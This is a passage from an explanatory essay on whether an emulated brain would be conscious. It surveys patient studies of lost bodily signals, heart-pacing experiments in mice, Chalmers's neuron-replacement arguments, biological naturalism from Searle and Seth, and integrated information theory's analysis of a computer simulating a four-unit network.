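*Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (Critchley and colleagues, 2001) compared such patients with healthy people using positron emission tomography, a type of brain scan. Activity in the patients' upper brainstem differed regardless of the task. In the cingulate and medial parietal cortex, areas near the midline of the brain, the difference depended on the situation. The patients also had subtly weaker emotional responses. The missing bodily changes evidently affected the brain but did not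 abolish emotion.

In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses* (2004), Heims, Mathias and colleagues tested social understanding and decisions, including with the gambling task. They concluded that people can manage without feedback from autonomic responses. If choosing well required a bodily reaction each time, these patients should have had the same trouble as people with orbitofrontal damage.

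The hypothesis may still hold in a weaker form, in which bodily reactions influence decisions but aren't necessary for them. In *Heart Rate Variability and Decision-Making*, people whose resting heart rhythm showed stronger control by the vagus nerve did better on the gambling task. But this is a correlation, and a brain that is good at deciding may also be good at regulating the heart.

Damasio also thinks the brain can simulate a bodily state that isn't occurring. A patient whose heart can't race might still have the brain activity that a racing heart would have caused, and could use it to decide. This would reconcile the hypothesis with the results from autonomic failure, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to test on patients. The hypothesis also becomes less of an obstacle to brain emulation, because an accurate model would copy the circuits that simulate bodily states.

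Findings from patients with autonomic failure don't justify the 2025 review's claim that the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotion is "rather overwhelming". These patients' symptoms often began in middle age, after decades in which their brains could learn from normal bodily reactions. Someone who had never had those reactions might make worse decisions.

### Feeling without the insula

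The insula is an area of cortex on each side of the brain that processes pain and other signals from the body. Some researchers came to regard it as the only source of human feelings. Damasio and colleagues (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, studied a patient who still had feelings after a brain infection, herpes simplex encephalitis, destroyed the insula on both sides. The team suggests that feelings arise first in the brainstem, and that the cortex then repeats the process and connects feelings with imagination and decisions.

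*The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* reports an interview with what appears to be the same patient, who claimed to have a sense of self. When the interviewer suggested that the patient's mind belonged to somebody else, the patient jokingly asked when the brain transplant had taken place.

Others have found similar results after wider damage. *Preserved self-awareness following extensive bilateral brain damage* (2012) describes a patient who kept self-awareness despite severe amnesia. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, describe a patient, possibly the same one, who still found pain distressing. However, six people who had recently had a stroke affecting one insula could feel pain without reacting to it emotionally.

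These cases are evidence against the idea that the insula is the only place where feelings arise. They are weaker evidence about whether a mind needs signals from the body, because those signals still reached the brainstem and other parts of the cortex.

### A racing heart

We can learn from patients what happens when bodily signals disappear, but not easily whether a particular signal causes a feeling. Fear makes the heart beat faster, so we can't tell from a correlation between the two whether the faster heartbeat also adds to the fear. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in mice by controlling the heart directly, in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*.

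The researchers used a virus to give the heart muscle cells a light-sensitive protein. Each mouse then wore a small vest with a light that shone through the skin of its chest, and every flash triggered a heartbeat. The light drove the heart at 900 beats per minute for half a second out of every two seconds, or seven or eight beats at a time. Control mice wore the same vest but lacked the protein.

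When the team paced the mice's hearts only on one side of a box, the mice didn't avoid that side, so the racing heart doesn't seem to have been unpleasant in itself. But it did make them more cautious in risky situations. On a raised maze with open and walled arms, the 16 paced mice spent less time in the open arms than the 16 controls. In another test, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. Pacing made no difference until one press in ten brought a mild electric shock. Three of the eight paced mice then failed to finish the session, while the controls kept pressing at about their usual rate. The controls became cautious only when three presses in ten brought a shock.

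Pacing the heart at 660 beats per minute, within its normal range, had no effect on anxiety-like behaviour, so the speed seems to matter more than the artificial control. Fast pacing also increased activity in the posterior insula. When the team silenced that area with a second light, all six mice finished the lever session despite the shocks, compared with one of six whose insula was still working. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex did not help. Silencing the insula did not make unpaced mice bolder, so it apparently reduced the heart's effect rather than anxiety in general. This fits the human cases, because an area can pass on the heart's influence without being necessary for every feeling.

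Mice can't report anxiety, and the experimenters knew which mice had the light-sensitive protein, although software tracked the animals' movements. Hsueh and colleagues also don't know which nerves carried the signal. Still, the experiment is much stronger causal evidence than the patients' memories, and it shows that the effect of a fast heartbeat depends on the surroundings.

Even false information about the body can affect people's emotions. Bermond and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt stronger emotions when they heard a fake recording of their own heart speeding up. In another study they cite, drugs that imitate some effects of adrenaline affected only healthy volunteers who said they judged their fear by bodily signs. An emulated person might therefore react to a simulated heart as people react to real ones. If a programming error made that heart race, the person might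 become anxious in risky situations and blame the situation.

### Losing one signal and losing them all

Bodily signals affect how strong an emotion feels, how cautiously an animal behaves and how much attention a person needs to move. Losing any one of the kinds in the table can change a person's mental life considerably. Yet people who have lost nearly all voluntary movement, touch and position sense below the neck, or normal automatic responses still think and feel. This is strong evidence that no single one of these is necessary for having a mind.

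As with lost limbs and replaced organs, these cases don't show that a mind could survive losing all sensation and movement at once. Waterman uses his eyes to guide his limbs. Someone with a broken neck still has the vagus nerve, and someone with autonomic failure can still feel a hand on the shoulder. A person who lost all sensation and movement couldn't tell us what it was like, as with the disconnected hemispheres. These cases also can't show whether the body's role is causal or constitutive, since all the patients still had living bodies that supplied their brains with blood and hormones.

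All of them also grew up with a body, and their brains learned from its signals for years before the illness or injury. An emulation of an adult would already have the results of that learning in its connections, so these patients are a reasonable guide to what the emulated person might tolerate. They are a much poorer guide to an emulation of a newborn brain that had to develop without a body.

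## Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Patients who lose sensation or movement still have a living brain, so their cases can't show whether a mind needs living tissue. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) explores that question in *Mind Uploading* with a thought experiment in which tiny robots gradually replace all the neurons in a person's brain. Each robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns how the neuron responds to its inputs, and then takes its place, sending the same signals to the same neighbours. In one of his examples, the robots replace 1% of the brain each month, which for a human brain would mean about 330 neurons a second for just over eight years.

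Chalmers calls the finished brain a functional isomorph of the original, meaning that its parts interact in the same pattern but are made of different material. He assumes such a brain is possible, which it would not be if neurons did something no computation could reproduce.

Functionalists expect the person to be conscious at the end, since the parts interact as before. Biological naturalists expect consciousness to disappear during the replacement, because the devices aren't living matter.

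### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a burn hurts. Chalmers's fading-qualia argument concludes that they would survive the replacement:

1. Devices can do everything that neurons do to each other, so robots could replace all of a person's neurons without changing how the brain works.
2. The person would then behave just as before, and would show no sign of noticing anything.
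3. If the finished brain has no qualia, they either vanished at a single replacement or faded over many.
4. They would not vanish at a single replacement.
5. They would not fade either, because the person would then be badly wrong about their own experience while reasoning and acting normally.
6. So the finished brain has qualia.

To defend the fourth step, Chalmers supposes that consciousness vanished when the robots replaced some part of the brain. They could have replaced that part in ten smaller pieces. Consciousness would then have either faded over the ten replacements or vanished with one of them, and that piece can be divided again. Someone who believes in sudden loss therefore has to say that replacing a single neuron, or part of one, ended consciousness.

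The fifth step is harder to defend. Suppose that halfway through, the person sees only in black and white. They look at a ripe tomato, call it bright red, and sincerely believe it looks as red as ever. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone whose mind otherwise works perfectly could be so wrong about their own experience. The philosopher Ned Block replies that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on biology, replacing the biology would change the person's experience even if they reported no change.

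Block's reply shows that the argument isn't a proof, but it doesn't make the black-and-white tomato any more believable. People do miss large changes in what they see, but they could usually notice them with attention, which wouldn't help someone halfway through the replacement.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the finished brain is conscious, its experiences might differ from the original's. Chalmers's dancing-qualia argument, from his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, is meant to exclude this:

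1. Suppose that an artificial copy of someone's visual circuits would make tomatoes look blue to them instead of red.
2. Surgeons could install the copy beside the original circuits, with a switch that puts one or the other in control.
3. Each time someone flipped the switch, the tomato would change colour in the person's experience.
4. Both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the person could not notice the change or remember it, even while staring at the tomato.
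5. It is implausible that experience could change so much without the person being able to notice.
6. So the copy would produce the same experience as the original.

Chalmers concludes that systems with the same causal organisation have the same conscious states, whether they are made of neurons or silicon. If he is right, a good enough emulation of a person would be conscious in the way the person was.

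### From consciousness to survival

An emulation that has the same kind of experiences as you might still be someone else. A molecule-for-molecule twin would also have the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed you and spared the twin, you would be dead. Chalmers therefore argues separately that a person would survive gradual replacement. In his example, robots replace 1% of Dave's brain each month. After the first month he is surely still Dave, and the same is true after each later month, so the person with the fully artificial brain after a hundred months is Dave.

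Someone could reply that Dave survives a little less each month, so the process slowly kills him. Chalmers answers that our brains' matter is also replaced over the years, and we don't think this slowly kills us. He adds that if Dave stays awake throughout, a single stream of consciousness connects the man at the start with the man at the end.

Engineers now imagine that technicians would slice up a dead brain and run the model later, so the replacement wouldn't be gradual. To cover this case, Chalmers speeds up the replacement from years to hours, then to seconds, and asks why replacing everything at once should be any different. But he also gives an argument for the opposite view. If a scan left Dave's brain unharmed, most people would call the man in the scanner Dave and the emulation a copy, and it's hard to see how destroying the man would make the copy Dave.

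Chalmers thinks each argument has a decent answer. An optimist can say that after a harmless scan Dave survives as both the man and the emulation. A pessimist can say that the intermediate stages are essential to survival, just as a ship may survive having its planks replaced one at a time, while a replica built from scratch would be a new ship. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before letting anyone scan and destroy his brain. He is reasonably confident only that people would survive gradual replacement, perhaps even if it also slowly changed how their minds worked.

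### Rainstorms and calculators

The philosopher John Searle objected that simulating a process does not produce its physical effects. For example, a computer model of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Searle thought consciousness was a higher-level property of processes in the brain, a view he called biological naturalism, and that a program that modelled those processes would therefore not be conscious.

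Functionalists answer that some processes do take place when a computer simulates them. In an online discussion of the post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, one commenter points out that a simulated calculator really adds, and that people can play old Atari games on an emulated console. Chalmers likewise distinguishes adding, which depends only on how a system's parts interact, from being wet, which also depends on what the parts are. He thinks his two arguments show that consciousness is like adding in this respect.

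Both sides accept both examples and disagree only about which one consciousness resembles, so neither comparison settles the question. Adding a simulated person to the simulated storm doesn't help, because that person would feel wet only if simulated people can feel things.

Searle's objection applies better to the end of the thought experiment than to the earlier stages. During the replacement, each device has real effects on the living neurons around it. But in Chalmers's version the robots may also send the processing by radio to a computer, and by the end one artificial neuron would affect another only through changes in the computer's memory. Chalmers thinks the causal organisation would stay the same. Integrated information theory implies that it may not, because the theory ties consciousness to the physical layout of the hardware. So someone could accept that a brain made of artificial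 neurons was conscious but still doubt that a program was.

### Seth's argument from staying alive

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who co-wrote the paper on islands of awareness, has made the most detailed recent case for biological naturalism. He argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He leaves open whether life has to be carbon-based.

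Seth starts from predictive processing, a group of theories in which the brain perceives by guessing what is causing its sensory signals and correcting the guess when the signals don't fit. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body and serve mainly to regulate it. For example, blood pressure rises briefly as you stand up, which keeps you from fainting. Seth thinks emotions and moods come from this kind of regulation, which would explain why they feel good or bad.

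The free energy principle, a mathematical theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, extends the idea from brains to single cells. A common way to write free energy is

F = D − ln p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of the sensory signals s under the organism's model. D, which is never negative, measures how far the organism's current guess about the causes of those signals is from the best possible guess. Unlikely signals add more to F: a signal with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1. An animal that is dangerously cold can reduce D by working out what is wrong, but it has to act, perhaps by moving into the sun, to make its signals more likely. Organisms that keep F low therefore tend to stay in conditions they can survive.

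Cells also keep rebuilding the material they are made of, which ordinary machines do not. They do this with energy from food, and physicists use the term free energy, in a different sense from F, for how much of that energy is available. Seth suggests that keeping a cell alive and reducing errors in perception may, in some physical sense, be the same process. If so, a computer could calculate F for a simulated body without doing what a living brain does.

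That suggestion is the weakest part of the case, and Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute it. Without it, the argument makes it likely that our brains evolved to predict things because prediction kept our ancestors alive. This may explain much of what our experience is like, but a machine that made predictions for some other reason might also be conscious. Seth says the easiest version of his view to defend is that we can understand consciousness only in light of our being alive.

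### Function and material in a neuron

In his other argument, which doesn't depend on prediction, Seth doubts that what a neuron does can be separated from what it is made of. If it can't, no silicon device could do the same job. One study he cites found that some spikes help protect the neuron itself from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so its signals are partly a by-product of its own upkeep. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives another example. Neurons use the gas nitric oxide as a signal, and it passes straight through cell membranes, so artificial neurons would have to detect it in an impractically large number of places.

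Function can depend on material even in electronics. In the 1990s the engineer Adrian Thompson used a process like natural selection to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components were relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room.

These examples show that an exact replacement would be extremely difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible. An artificial neuron wouldn't need protection from the damaging chemicals, but it could calculate when the living neuron would have fired to protect itself, and fire then. Seth could object that the device would only be simulating a metabolism. That may matter for consciousness, but it is Searle's objection again, and Seth could no longer support it by claiming that the device behaves differently from the neuron.

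### Replies to Seth

Philosophers and scientists who commented on Seth's article disagreed about what living systems have that machines lack. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner regards biological naturalism as indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but points out that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply, goes further and considers it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious, given hybrids of evolved and engineered material and the unexpected abilities of very simple systems.

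In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes Seth's defence of biological naturalism but thinks its starting point, predictive processing, is probably mistaken, at least in the ambitious form Seth favours. The title of Seth's reply to the commentaries, *The Stuff Matters*, suggests that he still thinks the brain's material is important.

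Outside the journal, Ruffini argues in *Computation & Consciousness* that the claim that consciousness is not computation depends on an ambiguity in the word "computation". This is less of a problem for Seth, who says he means the step-by-step symbol processing of ordinary digital computers and accepts that brains might compute in some broader sense. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, raises a more serious difficulty, which is that biological naturalists often don't make clear which property computers lack or why it matters. Metabolism is the obvious candidate, but pointing out that computers lack it doesn't explain why a conscious being would need it.

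### Small differences that add up

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) rejects the first premise of the fading-qualia argument, because he thinks nothing made of a different material can be a perfect functional duplicate. His main example is timing. An artificial neuron that responds a millisecond late functions slightly differently from the original. One such difference hardly matters, but billions of them could add up, and the person's behaviour would change in small ways too. We would then no longer have to choose between accepting that consciousness lasts and accepting that a person could behave normally while their experience faded.

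Chalmers has replied that an approximate copy is good enough. Neurons are noisy, so the same input doesn't always produce the same output. If a device's response falls within the range the neuron could have produced, the device is working as well as the neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom use the same standard, requiring only that a model's errors stay below the brain's own noise.

Godfrey-Smith answers that this compares only single responses. Neurons change as they are used, and metabolism and other processes in the living cell are always altering how they will respond next time. Small errors would therefore affect what the device later became. Engineers could make the device change with use too, but they would have to reproduce how those changes depend on everything else in the cell.

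Godfrey-Smith is probably right that exact duplicates are unrealistic. But a slight fever or a cup of coffee also changes how neurons respond, and people stay conscious. His objection works only if the differences between the replacements and the original neurons matter for experience, and he accepts that the objection alone doesn't show that they do.

Godfrey-Smith proposes that what does matter is electrical activity spread across large parts of the brain, such as the rhythms that appear in an EEG. In one experiment he describes, researchers showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates, and the flies' brain activity mostly followed the larger one. When the researchers linked the smaller object with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit, the flies became more likely to attend to it, and a natural brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second synchronized with its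 flicker. Godfrey-Smith thinks that such widespread activity combines sight, touch, mood and bodily feeling into one overall experience.

The experiment links the rhythm to attention, which may or may not involve consciousness in a fly. Block has also asked why flickering electric lights don't noticeably disturb our experience if these rhythms are so important. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but doesn't answer it.

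If he is right, an emulation on an ordinary computer would calculate these electrical patterns without having them. But an artificial brain made of the right kind of physical devices might have them, and he says it might not need to be alive. His view is therefore less strict than Seth's.

### How much of the cell to copy

A device that copied only a neuron's connections would miss the effects of chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, a philosophical critique of brain emulation, points out that these chemicals can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit, yet they don't appear in a connectome, the map of a brain's connections. Drugs can make people calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing the wiring. An emulation based on wiring alone might therefore have an energetic person's memories but be lethargic.

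Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two choices. One is to say that consciousness needs the biology itself, a theory he takes from Block, who suggests that consciousness arises from the brain's constant conversion between electrical and chemical signals. The other is to remain a functionalist but accept that the relevant functions lie below the level of whole neurons, perhaps far below. Chalmers could easily accept the second choice, because his devices already copy anything relevant inside or outside the neuron. But it would make emulation harder in practice. Emulation looked feasible because engineers hoped to copy the brain without understanding it or recording every detail, and each further level they have to copy makes that less realistic.

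The table shows what happens as the devices become more detailed.

| What the device reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Connections and their strengths | Dopamine, hormones and other chemicals that change how neurons fire |
| The effects of those chemicals too | The cell's upkeep, and electrical activity that spreads outside the synapses |
| The effects of upkeep and electrical activity, by calculation | The metabolism and electrical activity themselves |
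| Every molecule | Nothing, but the device is now a living neuron |

The version of the thought experiment in the last row can't show whether a mind needs living tissue, because it replaces living neurons with other living neurons. Functionalists and biological naturalists disagree most clearly about the third row.

"The same function" has a definite meaning only at a chosen level of detail. Mandelbaum notes that whether something counts as structure or function depends on what one is trying to explain. To a psychologist, the prefrontal cortex is a structure that carries out planning, while to a biochemist it is a way of organising molecules. A functionalist can reply that only one level matters for consciousness, but nobody knows which. If it turned out to be the level of individual molecules, functionalism would still be true in a sense, but it would offer little hope of a mind in silicon.

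Mandelbaum also worries that an emulation without consciousness would do nothing, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and someone who wanted nothing would have no reason to think or act. The worry is reasonable for a crude emulation that lacks the chemistry of motivation. It doesn't apply to Chalmers's fully replaced brain, which by definition acts as the person would have, whether or not it feels anything.

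### What biostasis practitioners expect

Some people already have a personal stake in these arguments. Biostasis is the long-term preservation of people after legal death, usually by freezing or chemical fixation, in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked people who work in the field whether they would regard emulation as a form of revival for themselves, assuming the emulation was as good as possible.

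Sixteen of the 22 respondents (73%) at least leaned towards thinking it would be revival and their experience would continue, and 13 of them mostly or fully expected this. Five (23%) at least leaned the other way, and one was unsure. The question allowed for neuromorphic hardware, which works more like neural tissue than an ordinary chip, so a respondent could say yes and still doubt that a standard computer would be enough.

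These figures come from a small and unusual group. McKenzie and colleagues found their respondents through their own professional networks and among speakers at a biostasis conference, and fewer than half of the 46 people they invited took part. Many respondents have invested careers or money in the idea that revival is possible. Philosophers are more divided about a similar case, a teletransporter that destroys the traveller and builds a copy from new matter. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards death. In a later survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 35% chose survival and 40% death, though none of these percentages is evidence about what would happen to the person.

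One respondent said that an accurate emulation of someone who believed in emulation would keep believing in it, while an emulation of a sceptic would probably be upset to learn that it was one. So asking emulated people whether they had survived would mostly reveal what they had thought beforehand.

### Could an experiment decide?

Chalmers's conclusion about consciousness depends on the claims that devices could do everything relevant that neurons do, and that someone who thinks and behaves normally could not be badly wrong about their own experience. Seth and Godfrey-Smith mainly dispute the first claim, and Block disputes the second. But to show that an emulation would not be conscious, biological naturalists also have to show that whatever the devices lack is necessary for experience.

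Researchers could test the claim about devices on a small scale by replacing a few neurons in an animal with artificial ones and watching for months to see whether the surrounding circuit behaved as before. If it didn't, they could add more of the cell's chemistry to the devices and try again. Seth describes mathematical measures that would help. They test whether activity at one level predicts its own future just as well without information from lower levels. If past spikes predicted later spikes equally well with and without chemical measurements, the devices probably wouldn't need to reproduce the chemistry.

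The claim about experience is much harder to test. Suppose a volunteer halfway through the replacement says that colours are fading. Chalmers could answer that the devices must be imperfect, because with perfect ones the volunteer would say the same things as before. If the volunteer says that nothing has changed, Seth could answer that the devices would produce those words whether or not the colours had faded. Volunteering yourself would not settle it, since you would say and remember the same things whether or not your colours had faded.

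A well-tested theory of consciousness might allow researchers to judge the devices without relying on what the volunteer says, but they would have tested it mostly on living people and animals. The neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper, one of the MIT researchers interviewed in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, doubts that the theory's predictions would necessarily hold for machines. Chalmers expects that most people will stop worrying once their friends and relatives have had part of their brains replaced and seem unchanged. He may well be right, but people would be just as reassured if their friends' experience had faded.

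## A four-unit network simulated on a computer

Supporters of integrated information theory think they can judge whether a machine is conscious from its physical wiring, without relying on its statements. They conclude that an ordinary computer would not be conscious in the way a brain is, even if it perfectly emulated one. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) worked through this reasoning in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, using a simple computer that simulates an even simpler network.

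### Consciousness as causal power

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*. He starts from experience and asks what a physical system must be like to have it. For example, experience is unified, since you don't see the left half of a room separately from the right half. He infers that a conscious system must affect itself as a whole, in a way its parts could not if they were separated. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, derive further requirements from other properties of experience, such as its particular content and its structure.

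A system has causal power over itself if its present state depends on its previous state and affects its next one. According to the theory, consciousness is identical to causal power that meets all the requirements. A brain would therefore not need a body to be conscious. Signals from the body could change what the brain experiences, but they would come from outside the conscious system, which supporters of the theory place mainly in the back of the cortex.

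The theory uses two measures, both called phi. Small phi, φ, is the causal power a system loses under the least damaging cut. If φ is zero, the system is only a collection of parts. When several overlapping groups of units have a φ above zero, the theory counts only the group with the highest φ as conscious and calls it a complex. Big phi, Φ, measures how much consciousness the complex has by adding up the causal power of every combination of its units and the ways their causes and effects overlap.

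### A loop and a chain

Two units are enough to show how φ works. Suppose A and B can each be on or off. In a loop, each unit copies the other's last state. In a chain, B copies A's last state, but A turns on or off at random, regardless of B. A is currently on and B is off.

To cut a connection, we replace its signal with a coin toss. We then take one possible next state, in which A is off and B is on, and compare its probability before the cut (p) with its probability after it (q):

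loss = log₂(p / q)

| | p, nothing cut | q, signal from B to A cut | q, signal from A to B cut | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1 | 1/2 (loss of 1 bit) | 1/2 (loss of 1 bit) | 1 bit |
| Chain | 1/2 | 1/2 (no loss) | 1/4 (loss of 1 bit) | 0 |

Any cut to the loop makes its future less certain, so the loop is integrated. In the chain, B never affected A, so cutting that direction changes nothing and φ is zero. The theory's full formula also weights the loss by probability, repeats the calculation for the previous state, and keeps the smaller result, but φ for the chain is still zero.

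The same reasoning applies to networks of any size in which signals only travel forwards. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain why people can be conscious without the cerebellum. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but its circuits mostly send signals forwards and have few links with each other.

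The loop would also lose one bit if both units were off, because each could still respond to the other. The theory therefore predicts that silent neurons can contribute to consciousness, as long as they can fire.

### The 117-unit computer

Findlay and colleagues simulated a network of four units, P, Q, R and S, each a simple logic gate. Each unit is either on or off, so the network has 16 possible states, and a table with 16 rows can specify which state follows each one.

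The computer that simulates it has 117 units. It stores the table as its program and keeps the current state of P, Q, R and S in four data registers. A circuit called a multiplexer uses the current state to find the next one in the table. A buffer holds that next state until the computer's clock lets the data registers change. Each step takes eight updates of the computer's units, and from step to step the registers go through exactly the same sequence of states as the original network.

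The results below are from Marshall and colleagues' later account.

| | Original network | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| φ of the whole system | Above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for its size | 6 or less in each complex |

The team then programmed the computer to simulate a different four-unit network, which follows Rule 110. This network's causal structure was very different from the first one's, but the computer still consisted of small, simple complexes. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), these are parts such as the memory registers and the clock, and their causal structure would be the same whatever the computer was simulating.

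The chain helps explain why the computer has no φ as a whole. A computer's clock drives the other parts, but they normally send nothing back to it, so a group that includes the clock and any of those parts has a φ of zero. Marshall and colleagues also point to bottlenecks, where many signals must pass through a few components. These features remain when engineers build a larger computer or load a different program. A supporter of the theory told Communications of the ACM that a transistor typically receives signals from only a couple of others. A neuron in the cortex receives them from thousands of cells.

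### Which parts count

One could object that the team analysed the computer at the wrong level. If we treat eight updates as one step and look only at the four data registers, the computer seems to have the same structure as the original network.

The theory allows larger units and longer steps, and the ones that count are those that give the highest φ. But a larger unit must itself be integrated, because otherwise a unified system could be built from parts that are not unified. P and Q are separate gates in the original network. In the computer, their registers depend on the same program and multiplexer, so the hardware doesn't divide neatly into one part that acts as P and another that acts as Q. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer doesn't reproduce the original's causal structure at these larger scales either.

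This answer follows from the theory's rules, which functionalists don't accept. They can say that the computational level is the one that matters for a mind, whatever the transistors are doing. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues the functionalist side of this dispute.

The computer seems to meet Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation, because each state of its four registers matches one state of the network and the registers change by the same rule. That definition covers the rule that the states follow, whereas integrated information theory also covers which physical parts make them follow it. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) makes the similar point that two systems can go through the same internal states and still differ in causal structure. So even an emulation that reproduced every neuron's activity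 could lack the causal structure of the brain it copied.

### Moving an emulated person to another machine

Findlay and colleagues are more cautious about brains than about their small network, saying only that a digital computer could "possibly" simulate the neurons in a brain without replicating its experience. No one can come close to calculating φ for a whole brain or a real computer, so the claim about brains depends on the hardware behaving the same way at every size.

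An earlier essay, *Consciousness* (2014), compares a simulated brain with a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. The comparison resembles Searle's rainstorm, but here the simulation lacks causal power, which doesn't have to come from living cells. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. That makes the theory less restrictive than Seth's biological naturalism.

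The best candidates are neuromorphic computers, in which many small circuits work at once and signal to each other somewhat as neurons do. On the embodied view that Cappuccio describes, someone else might wake up after an emulation was moved to new hardware. According to integrated information theory, nobody would wake up if the old machine had the right causal structure and the new one was an ordinary server, although the emulation would still say that nothing had changed. On this theory, a company that rented out computers could end its customers' consciousness by switching to cheaper hardware.

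Supporters of the theory also have to accept that a person's consciousness could fade without the person noticing, which Chalmers finds implausible. If the robots replacing a person's neurons sent their calculations by radio to a central computer, the person's consciousness would shrink or vanish as more of the work moved there. The person might remain conscious if the robots instead did the calculations themselves and affected each other as neurons do.

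No one has yet shown that a neuromorphic computer would meet the theory's criteria for consciousness. Marshall and colleagues propose to model one while it simulates a small network. They say the computer might have little causal structure, a rich structure unrelated to the network, or one that resembles the network's. A network of 117 units has about 10³⁵ possible states, and the team could analyse the ordinary computer only because its bottlenecks allowed shortcuts. Neuromorphic machines, which are the most likely to be conscious on this theory, lack those bottlenecks and are therefore the hardest to check.

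### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, attack the idea that consciousness depends on causal structure at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers could in principle rebuild any network that contains loops as a network without loops, which would give the same outputs for the same inputs.
2. The two networks would then give the same answers in any experiment, including answers about what they experience.
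3. According to integrated information theory, the original may be conscious but the rebuilt one can't be.
4. If researchers believe both networks' answers, the theory is false.
5. If they believe only the original's, no experiment could show that they are right.
6. So the theory is either false or outside science.

To rebuild three steps of the loop of A and B, for example, we can lay out four pairs of units in a row and have each pair copy the one before it, swapping the two values. The last pair ends up in the same state as the loop after three steps, but signals only travel forwards, so φ is zero. Unfolding one second of a human brain's activity this way, in steps of a millisecond, would take about a thousand copies of the brain. That is wildly impractical, but the argument depends only on unfolding being possible.

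One reply is that researchers can use more than outward answers as evidence. A brain scan or an X-ray would easily distinguish the two networks. If internal measurements didn't count, the same argument would rule out almost every theory of consciousness. But a scan shows only that the networks differ, which everyone already knew. Someone would still have to show that the difference matters for experience.

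Marshall and colleagues' approach is to test the theory on healthy adults, whose consciousness isn't in doubt, and then extend it to harder cases. They think intelligence and consciousness may go together in humans because evolution favoured brains that had both, so people's reports can be reliable even if a computer's identical reports are not. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reject another defence, which is that each of us knows from our own case that experience exists and what it is like.

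The unfolding argument shows that asking an emulated person could never confirm the theory's claim about emulation, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong. The person's answers couldn't confirm the functionalists' view either, so the case for the theory has to come from how well it explains human consciousness.

### Aaronson's grids

Another objection is that the theory implies that the wrong systems are conscious. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that some very simple circuits would have an enormous Φ if they were large enough. The best-known example is a flat grid of XOR gates, each of which turns on when its inputs differ and sends its output to its neighbours. If every gate is off, all the inputs match, so the grid stays off forever.

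The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, notes that on Aaronson's simplified version of the theory, the integrated information of such a grid can grow with the square root of the number of gates. A grid with four times as many gates would have twice as much, and an engineer could keep adding gates until the grid had more integrated information than a human brain.

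In a 14-page reply, which Aaronson made public in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepts that the grid would be conscious. In the reply's title, he advises Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. He argues that an experience of empty space is still an experience, and that a grid has the right structure to have one.

In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) think the problem comes from treating Φ as the only measure of consciousness. Their group includes Seth, who does not support the theory. They suggest also measuring how much the experience changes over time and how complex its structure is. An inactive grid would have a high Φ but score zero for change and very low for complexity. It would experience a blank expanse, with no objects and no sense of time passing.

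This makes the grid much less like a giant mind, but the result is still odd. A sheet of gates that never does anything would still have an experience, while an emulated person who could describe their childhood might have none beyond traces in scattered parts of the computer. Our intuitions about unfamiliar systems may be wrong, but anyone who accepts for that reason that the grid is conscious can't then deny that the emulated person is conscious because a conscious computer seems strange.

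### Φ in a real brain

Nobody has ever calculated Φ for a real physical system, and Barrett and colleagues argue that it is not even well defined for one. The formula requires that a system's present state alone determine the probabilities of its next state, but a brain's next state often depends on earlier states too.

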